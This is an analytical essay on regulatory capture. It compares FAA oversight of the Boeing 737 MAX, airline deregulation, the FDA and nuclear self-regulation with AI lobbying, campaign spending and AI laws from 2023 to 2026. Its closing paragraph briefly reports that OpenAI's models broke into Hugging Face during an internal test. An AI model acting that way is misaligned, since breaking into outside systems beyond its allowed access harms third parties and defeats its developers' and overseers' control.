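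### How the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX came out of a long series of modest changes, as the 12th variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. When the FAA reviews a variant, it concentrates on what has changed, and the manufacturer doesn't have to meet every newer standard. Boeing, for example, won an exception that let it leave out a warning system that had been common on newly certified designs since 1982.

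This procedure gave Boeing a reason to make new features look minor. The two crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), Boeing employees decided in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They feared that calling it new would lead to "a greater certification and training impact".

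Experts disagree about how much the procedure mattered. A special committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation reported that everyone it asked thought fully certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". International reviewers found that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety standards. An AI regulator that examined only how each model differed from its predecessor would need such criteria too.

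The FAA has let company employees do some of its certification work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual company engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme that the FAA created in 2005 and fully introduced in 2009, Boeing chose and managed its own representatives, and company managers stood between them and the FAA's experts.

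In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91, raising its share from 32% to 87%. The FAA's office for Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, to oversee about 1,500 company representatives. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

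Some of these representatives had important safety information that the FAA lacked. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew of the test told the FAA, and no rule required them to. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft. Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about the redesign agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

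FAA experts opposed two other decisions. One concerned the cables that control the MAX's rudder. In 1989 fragments of an exploding engine had cut the hydraulic lines of a DC-10, and 112 people died when it crash-landed in Iowa. The FAA told Boeing in 1997 that new engines on the 737 would mean another review of its flight controls. The MAX had new, larger engines, but FAA managers let Boeing keep the cable design against the advice of at least 18 agency officials. The responsible manager replied that the FAA had followed its rules and procedures.

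In the other dispute, Boeing wanted to remove copper foil that protected the wings of its 787 from lightning. It built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019, Boeing appealed, and FAA management reversed the decision on 1 March. One FAA official told the committee's staff that the finished wings put managers under great pressure, because Boeing could cite the cost of scrapping them.

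The committee also blamed complacency at Boeing and the FAA, which it attributed to the industry's safety record. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Congress shared their confidence, and on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first MAX crash, a new law required the FAA to hand over more work to companies. It included an instruction to "delegate fully", according to the legal database CounselStack.

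### What changed after the crashes

Elias (2021) reports in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that Congress repealed two of the 2018 provisions in December 2020 and made it illegal to put undue pressure on company representatives. The FAA now has to approve each representative directly and can no longer delegate the review of key safety features, according to Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification*. But the overall structure stayed in place, as Flying's *Briefing* (2021) pointed out.

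These changes in rules and practice count as institutional learning, though Congress acted only after two disasters and the changes didn't solve every problem. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The fault was in manufacturing, not design approval, but the head of the FAA told the Senate that the FAA had been "too hands off". The agency limited Boeing's production and sent more inspectors into its factories.

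In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft, a job the agency had taken over in 2019. This may have been a sensible response to better work at Boeing, or the start of a gradual return to too much delegation. It will take several years of inspection results to tell which.

### Cases that count against inevitable capture

The Civil Aeronautics Board was one of Stigler's best examples, but Congress voted to phase it out only seven years after he published his article. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on why air travel cost so much. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control, and some charged about half as much as regulated airlines on similar routes. Most large airlines opposed deregulation, although United came to support it. The economist Alfred Kahn, who became the board's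 chairman in 1977, began loosening its rules. Under the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, the board lost its authority over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and closed at the end of 1984.

Airline deregulation is strong evidence that a captured agency doesn't have to stay captured. Passengers were a large, scattered group, and they won because a few politicians and officials did the organizing for them. But by then the airlines had already enjoyed four decades of protection. Reformers also only had to remove rules, which is easier than building an agency that can judge a complicated product.

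The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which grew stronger with age and experience, is a better precedent for that harder task. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that the agency's concern for its reputation among doctors, scientists, legislators and the public helps explain its behaviour. Approving a drug that later kills people damages that reputation. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide greatly improved it, and Congress gave the FDA more authority in 1962.

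Concern for its reputation may make the FDA too cautious, because patients who die waiting for a useful drug attract less attention than patients killed by a drug. Nor does that concern always prevent leniency. In 1995 the FDA approved the painkiller OxyContin with a label stating, without good evidence, that its slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. The official who had led the medical review was working for the manufacturer within about three years. The case shows that an agency with a strong reputation can make serious mistakes, though it doesn't prove that the official exchanged approval for a job.

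Companies sometimes help police one another. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the problem and reduced the emergency cooling. Few people at other plants learned of it. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. Later that year, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share lessons and inspect each other's plants.

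INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies, rate each plant, and chief executives hear how their plants compare with the rest. The ratings can also affect insurance costs. Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that companies accepted this because another bad accident anywhere could have ruined them all. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades, though stricter federal rules and better equipment probably helped too.

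INPO also relied on a regulator with the power to close plants. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without seeing enough improvement. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to act, and the company's top executives left.

Neither body prevented another near miss at Davis-Besse. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's staff had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the company wait until February. The inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the company's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay, but the commission's chairman disputed this conclusion. More than 20 years after Three Mile Island, the industry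 was much safer, but people had still got used to a visible warning, the acid deposits that had been building up on the lid for years.

AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's reasons to cooperate, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But American nuclear companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they could share information without losing customers. Frontier developers compete directly, and an inspector from a rival might learn valuable secrets.

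### Telling capture from honest agreement

The House committee's report, by the Democratic majority's staff, attributed the FAA's failures to regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. A regulator may agree with a company because the company is right, but people often use "capture" for any decision they think is too favourable to an industry.

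Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a new policy and agency. The remedies differ because abolishing a weakly captured agency would end the benefits it still provides.

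By this standard, the MAX crashes are weaker evidence of capture than they first appear. The FAA didn't know about the simulator result, and its Boeing office didn't know about the redesign of MCAS. A regulator isn't captured just because a company withholds information from it. An office with 24 engineers may also fail because it has too much work. The disputes over the rudder cables and the lightning foil are better evidence, because FAA managers knew the objections and sided with Boeing, but neither issue caused the crashes. The managers may also have honestly thought the risks were small. The committee was especially troubled that, in the cable dispute, they overruled so many experts without persuasively answering their concerns.

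If there was capture at the FAA, it was weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense. American air travel remained very safe, and few people think it would be safer without a regulator.

Large companies can gain from a rule without having captured the regulator. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug testing, which may protect patients but costs large firms relatively less than small ones. Carpenter showed in a 2004 paper that established drug companies can have an advantage even when the regulator wants only to serve the public, because the regulator knows more about them and has less reason to be cautious.

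The table lists evidence that would help to separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | More likely under capture | More likely under honest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How managers answer their own experts | They cite procedure, cost or the company's schedule | They answer the technical objection in writing |
| Details of the rule | They fit the industry's interest but not the stated purpose, like the Texas truck limits | They serve the stated purpose even where this costs the industry money |
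| Response to new findings | Fast when a finding favours the industry, slow when it doesn't | About equally fast in both cases |
| Experts with no ties to the industry | Most disagree with the regulator | Most reach the same conclusion |
| Officials who later join the industry | They had favoured their future employers | They had treated all companies alike |

A single decision rarely shows whether an industry has captured its regulator, and a count of decisions can mislead. An agency that sides with companies in 15 of 20 appeals may only be correcting its mistakes, since companies choose which decisions to appeal and usually pick the ones they expect to win. Outsiders need to read the agency's reasons to judge whether it sided with companies on the merits, which is almost impossible to prove if the agency keeps those reasons secret.

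### When time works for the regulator

Delay helps a regulator if the company loses money while it waits. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so Kelsey had to keep finding grounds to block thalidomide. Congress ended this automatic approval in 1962, and after that a company with weak evidence lost sales for as long as the FDA remained unconvinced. Boeing's lightning foil shows how a company can put the pressure back on the regulator by building the product first. An AI developer could do something similar by training an expensive model and promising it to customers before any review began.

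A regulator also benefits from time only if it can keep good staff and let them test products themselves. Otherwise, each year that it delegates testing to the industry leaves it less able to check the industry's work. This is especially difficult in AI, because companies can pay much more than governments and knowledge goes out of date quickly. An AI agency could become dependent on industry within a few years, long before it reached the "old age" stage of Bernstein's life cycle of regulatory agencies.

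Organized opponents can make up for some of the public's weakness. Stigler noticed that states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later, presumably because farmers didn't want to pay higher fees. Insurers, unions or businesses that buy AI systems could play a similar role if unsafe models cost them money. But they wouldn't necessarily represent everyone else, since a business that wants reliable software may care little about risks to people who aren't its customers.

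Comparisons help too. Passengers could see what unregulated airlines charged in California, and Americans could see what thalidomide had done in other countries. Such comparisons may be harder to find for AI, because developers often release the same model almost everywhere at once. Governments could create them by allowing a new system into a few settings or regions first. That would give a regulator evidence from outside the company while most of the public was still using the older system.

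## How AI lobbying and AI law have developed since 2023

AI regulation has had about four years to grow stronger or weaker, while aviation, drug and nuclear regulators have had decades. At the start of 2023, no US law dealt specifically with the most capable AI models, and few lobbyists worked on them. Both the rules and the campaigns to shape them have grown since then, so their history is an early test of whether time has helped the regulators or the companies.

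### Lobbyists in Washington

For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres. They work for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules.

| Year | Lobbyists who reported AI work | Change on the year before | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | | 11% |
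| 2021 | 1,269 | −3% | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | +5% | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | +66% | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | +40% | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | +15% | 26% |

AI lobbying grew sharply in the year after ChatGPT's release and has grown more slowly each year since. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of AI lobbyists in 2025, counting each lobbyist once per client. Unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for the rest.

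The count is rough because it includes lobbyists who spent the year on taxes and mentioned AI once, and misses those who wrote "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centres. It also covers many kinds of business with different aims. Software companies did less than a third of the corporate lobbying, and hospitals, arms makers and film studios also hired lobbyists. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 31 clients with the most AI lobbyists.

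Tanglis and O'Grady believe the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their numbers can't establish that. Companies hire lobbyists when they expect new rules, so a rise in lobbying is also a sign that legislators have become more interested in regulating AI.

Lobbying spending has also risen, though the published figures are inconsistent. *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, more than the record reported for the last quarter of that year. The two counts probably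 use different definitions, so only the upward trend is reliable.

Frontier developers started lobbying late but are catching up. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million more in the second quarter, bringing its 2026 spending above its total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

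### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

The companies' leaders and investors have put far more into elections. Most of the money goes through super PACs, US campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

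AI political spending supports two opposing camps. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, and its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). An earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), says it also wants to punish state legislators who push for AI rules. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

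In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) put direct spending on congressional races at $72.3 million by 6 November. Pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Stan cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million. Mancur Olson's argument about scattered groups implies the opposite balance, but the groups that want stricter rules spent more because an AI company is among their main backers. By Gage's count, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, though Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections.

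The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. The industry's network helped defeat Bores, who came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

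After that, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was becoming.

| Network | Main backers | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists; OpenAI's president | Lost all three competitive races that Gage lists; won in safe seats and one Florida district |
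| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees; teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic campaigners and donors | All six candidates it opposed lost |

These results mostly follow party lines, although they look like a heavy defeat for the industry. Gage names 13 candidates in notable races whom Leading the Future or Public First supported. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In the Florida district, Leading the Future backed the winning Democrat and Public First backed the losing Republican. The two groups with perfect records both opposed the same Ohio senator, so together they had ten different targets. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

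White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI groups had together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the money spent on the losing side came from the cryptocurrency industry and went to a single Senate race in Ohio, so the totals are weak evidence about AI spending.

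Voters rejected the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Chow (2026) thinks opposition to data centres helped shape key races (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local contests (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Both may be right about different voters. Someone angry about an electricity bill may also have no view on whether a model could help make a weapon.

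Wins and losses are also a poor measure of what campaign money buys. White points out that the crypto network's power in Congress depended largely on lawmakers being afraid of it. Election results don't show when a legislator drops a bill to avoid an attack like the one on Bores. Influence of this kind probably fell in November, and Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less. That influence may return, since Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and has promised to fight in 2028. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that super PACs on both sides have moved into state elections too.

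### What researchers have found about capture

Spending figures leave out less visible influence, such as a company's power to decide what legislators talk about. To study this, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and foundations. They did not invite anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

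| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
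| Media capture | Influence through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money or favours for officials and candidates | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting the making of rules | 1 |
| Information overload | Flooding officials with more than they can read | 1 |

Such a ranking can quickly go out of date. Donations scored low, but the super PAC Leading the Future was formed 18 months later. One expert who didn't count donations as a main channel in early 2024 thought they would probably become one.

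Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. One described something close to normalization of deviance in how laws are enforced. Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, and officials who didn't understand the technology had failed to apply existing rules to it, sometimes for ten years. The expert thought each year without enforcement "normalizes the lack of enforcement".

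Several experts worried that companies' voluntary policies would set the agenda for law. This has since largely happened. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing. But legislators trying to learn from the best existing practice might have written the same rule, so the outcome is consistent with both learning and capture.

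Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead of interviews. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, then found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. The articles covered four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI law and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

The most common categories were influence over public debate and what Birhane and colleagues call "elusion of law", which includes violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers consider the situation an emergency.

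Their list is a useful guide to what reporters and officials should look for, but the count is weak evidence of how much capture has occurred. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking the law without influencing any regulator. An executive who says a rule will stifle innovation may be right, or may fail to persuade anyone.

Neither study can show how often influence failed. Suppose that companies fight 100 proposed rules and defeat 20. A researcher who collects accounts of influence will hear much more about the 20 than the 80, even though the companies usually lost. The studies also can't show what policy would have been without the influence, because legislators reject many bills that no company opposes. A better design would start with every AI bill in a set of legislatures, record who lobbied on each, and compare the outcomes of similar bills that did and didn't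 meet opposition. It would still miss bills that legislators didn't introduce because they feared opposition.

### Oversight gained and lost

The laws themselves are easier to trace. The table lists the main changes since 2023 and what came before each, though the earlier events didn't necessarily cause the changes.

| Date | Event | What came before | Oversight | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
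| Oct 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government | ChatGPT's success; warnings from AI scientists | Gain | No longer in force |
| Aug 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force | Three years of negotiation and heavy lobbying | Gain | In force, with some rules late |
| Sep 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | A campaign by developers and investors | Loss | A milder law has taken its place |
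| Jan 2025 | President Trump repeals Biden's order | The November 2024 election | Loss | A voluntary scheme covers some of the same ground |
| Jul 2025 | The Senate strikes out a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Lobbying for the ban by technology companies and against it by states | Loss averted | Supporters still want a national law that overrides the states |
| Sep 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | The veto and an expert report | Gain | In force since January 2026 |
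| Dec 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Failed attempts in Congress | Attempted loss | The main frontier laws survive |
| Dec 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Industry lobbying; California's law | Gain, smaller than planned | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| May 2026 | EU negotiators agree to delay rules for high-risk uses | Requests from companies; late technical standards | Loss | Most of these rules start in December 2027 |
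| Jun 2026 | Trump signs an order on early access to models; officials make Anthropic withdraw two | Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Gain, at officials' discretion | In use, with few public details |
| Jul 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | A contest between bills that OpenAI and Anthropic supported | Gain | Takes effect in January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| Oct 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission confirms an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI | Safety incidents at both companies | Gain | The inquiry continues |

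SB 1047 would have gone further than any AI law the states have passed since. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly independent audit. California's attorney general could have sued over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta, many investors and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill, while Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

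Governor Gavin Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, and so might give the public false confidence about smaller ones. He then asked a group of experts for advice, which led to the California report on frontier AI policy. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener. The new law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require audits or a way to shut a model down.

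Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 applies only to large developers of large models, so the objection in Newsom's veto message still applies. The main change is that SB 53 requires less of those developers. This fits the industry's interest better than it fits Newsom's stated reason for the veto, which is a sign of capture. The expert report is some evidence against capture, since it favoured transparency and gave Newsom a reason to act early that hadn't come from the industry.

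New York's law changed in a similar way over six months. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. They removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Developers still have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The state has opened registration for the companies the law covers.

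In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported rival bills. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported a bill to shield frontier developers from liability for certain disasters, including those that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. Anthropic's preferred bill would have made developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. Anthropic also supported SB 315, the law that passed in July. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster said that month that this requirement raised the bar. The audits begin in 2028, two years later than they would have under SB 1047.

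### The attempts to override state law

Companies that dislike having 50 sets of state rules can try to have them replaced with one federal rule or blocked altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for it there, said in September that the idea was not dead. Supporters tried again that autumn without success.

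On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. The order could not repeal the laws itself. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer. These are fairly good signs for the gradualists, because a national campaign backed by the White House failed to stop three large states from passing AI laws.

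There is a reasonable case for one national standard, since developers sell the same model everywhere and state laws could conflict. Its merit depends on how much it requires of developers in exchange for overriding state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would override some state laws. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval for the most powerful models and overrides less state law.

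That forecast depends on several uncertain conditions. By Hashim's early estimate, Democrats could hold 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67, so 11 Republicans would have to join them. Trump may sign such a bill, but that is not assured. Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different types of Democrat won, with little consensus on AI.

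### Delay in Europe

The EU AI Act has the widest reach of any law in the table. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were originally due to start in August 2026.

Companies had tried to shape the law from the beginning. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption that would have helped it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a pause. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, openly called for deregulation in October, and the Commission proposed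 the delay in November.

The Commission also postponed the rules because the bodies that write technical standards were far behind, and without those standards companies wouldn't have known exactly how to comply. It might have postponed the rules even without lobbying. Still, if it had wanted to keep pressure on companies, it could have delayed only the parts that depended on missing standards, or asked for interim reports.

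### Power over releases without a licensing law

Until 2026 the US government had no practical way to keep a model off the market. It gained one after Anthropic revealed the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. That ability also persuaded Amodei to call for binding rules.

Trump's June order set up a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called this a licensing system in practice.

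This is the strongest oversight in the table and the hardest to check. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Officials may have had excellent technical reasons for the June decision, but they could also use the same power to punish a company that had annoyed the White House or to favor a friendly one. Without the officials' written reasons, the public can't tell which of these happened.

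The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry has a firmer legal basis. The agency has long had authority over unfair and deceptive business practices, and has used it to demand documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry began in the same summer as the Hugging Face breach, and its focus on safety incidents suggests a connection. The agency didn't need a new AI law, so the inquiry shows one way to act when legislatures are slow. But consumer protection law mostly concerns whether a company misled people or treated them unfairly, so it may not cover a developer that describes a dangerous model honestly.

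### When strict rules favour large firms

Most of the examples so far involve companies trying to weaken rules, but critics accuse Anthropic of pushing for stricter ones to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it was using fear to capture its regulators. On this view, mandatory testing would protect the companies that can afford it, much as the Civil Aeronautics Board protected established airlines.

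If testing a model costs $5 million, a developer that spends $1 billion on training would pay an extra 0.5%, while one that spends $50 million would pay an extra 10%. A threshold that exempts the smaller company removes most of this disadvantage. Amodei proposes one based on computing power, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The disadvantage then falls on companies just above the threshold and on those that might have grown past it.

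One of the experts in Wei and colleagues' interviews thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs billions, because that cost already keeps small companies out. Only three of the 17 interviews raised the use of AI policy to affect competition. Another expert suggested that a large company may want the law to copy its existing practice, so that its rivals must pay to catch up while it changes nothing. This motive fits Anthropic better than a simple wish to shut out newcomers, since Anthropic already tests its models for several of the dangers on Amodei's list.

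The reply is that Anthropic would also be subject to the rule. The government could block its models, as officials did in June 2026. Amodei also wants to limit this power to four kinds of risk and protect it from political favouritism. A firm that hoped to control its regulator would probably prefer vaguer limits.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) objects more broadly to hurried AI laws, arguing that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to AI, but they are a reason for careful design more than for delay, because the gap in knowledge may be wider in five years. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies, as well as AI developers, are a danger to a central regulator,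 because they may press it to protect them from competition by AI. The wide range of industries lobbying on AI in Washington makes this a serious worry.

Who tests AI models may matter more than how strict the tests are. Amodei would accept as the tester either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Private testers could attract better engineers by paying more than the government does. But if developers choose and pay the testers, they will have the same reason to be lenient as Boeing's company representatives had. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the testers and charging developers a standard fee.

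Strict rules don't appear to have protected Anthropic much from competition so far, because hardly any are in force. The charge that Anthropic seeks such protection would be more convincing if it supported rules that cost its rivals money and opposed comparable rules that cost Anthropic more. Its large donations to the safety campaign are a reason to watch for this. A movement that depends on one developer may hesitate to demand things that developer opposes, such as a long pause in training.

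### Whether oversight has grown

In absolute terms, oversight has grown. In early 2023 a US developer could train and release any model without telling anyone how it had tested the model. By December 2026 California required developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois were about to follow. Developers also faced European fines, a federal inquiry and the possibility that officials would stop a release.

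Apart from SB 53, most AI policy changes between September 2024 and December 2025 weakened oversight or tried to, and they followed elections and lobbying campaigns more than new evidence about safety. Most changes in 2026 strengthened oversight, after a powerful new model and several incidents gave officials something to respond to. This suggests that governments can learn from events short of a disaster. Different election results might have changed the pattern, though, and much of the federal progress depends on decisions that officials can reverse quickly.

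Oversight has probably fallen behind the AI systems it covers. The next table compares three legal delays with the growth in the length of software tasks that the best models can complete, using doubling times of seven months and 135 days from METR and Greenblatt.

| Delay | Months | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 135 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's introduction to SB 53 taking effect | 23 | 10 times | 36 times |
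| New York legislators' vote to the RAISE Act taking effect | 19 | 7 times | 19 times |
| Illinois's signature to the start of audits | 18 | 6 times | 17 times |

Task length doesn't measure danger, and the duties in these laws, such as publishing a framework, apply to new models as well as old ones. But disclosure does less good if models change faster than outsiders can understand what the companies disclose. Such rapid change is more likely given METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. Irwin and colleagues attribute much of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own development work.

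That work happens before release, where outside oversight is weakest. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The government's new power mainly covers models that a company has released or is about to release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a veto over releases would not have prevented it.
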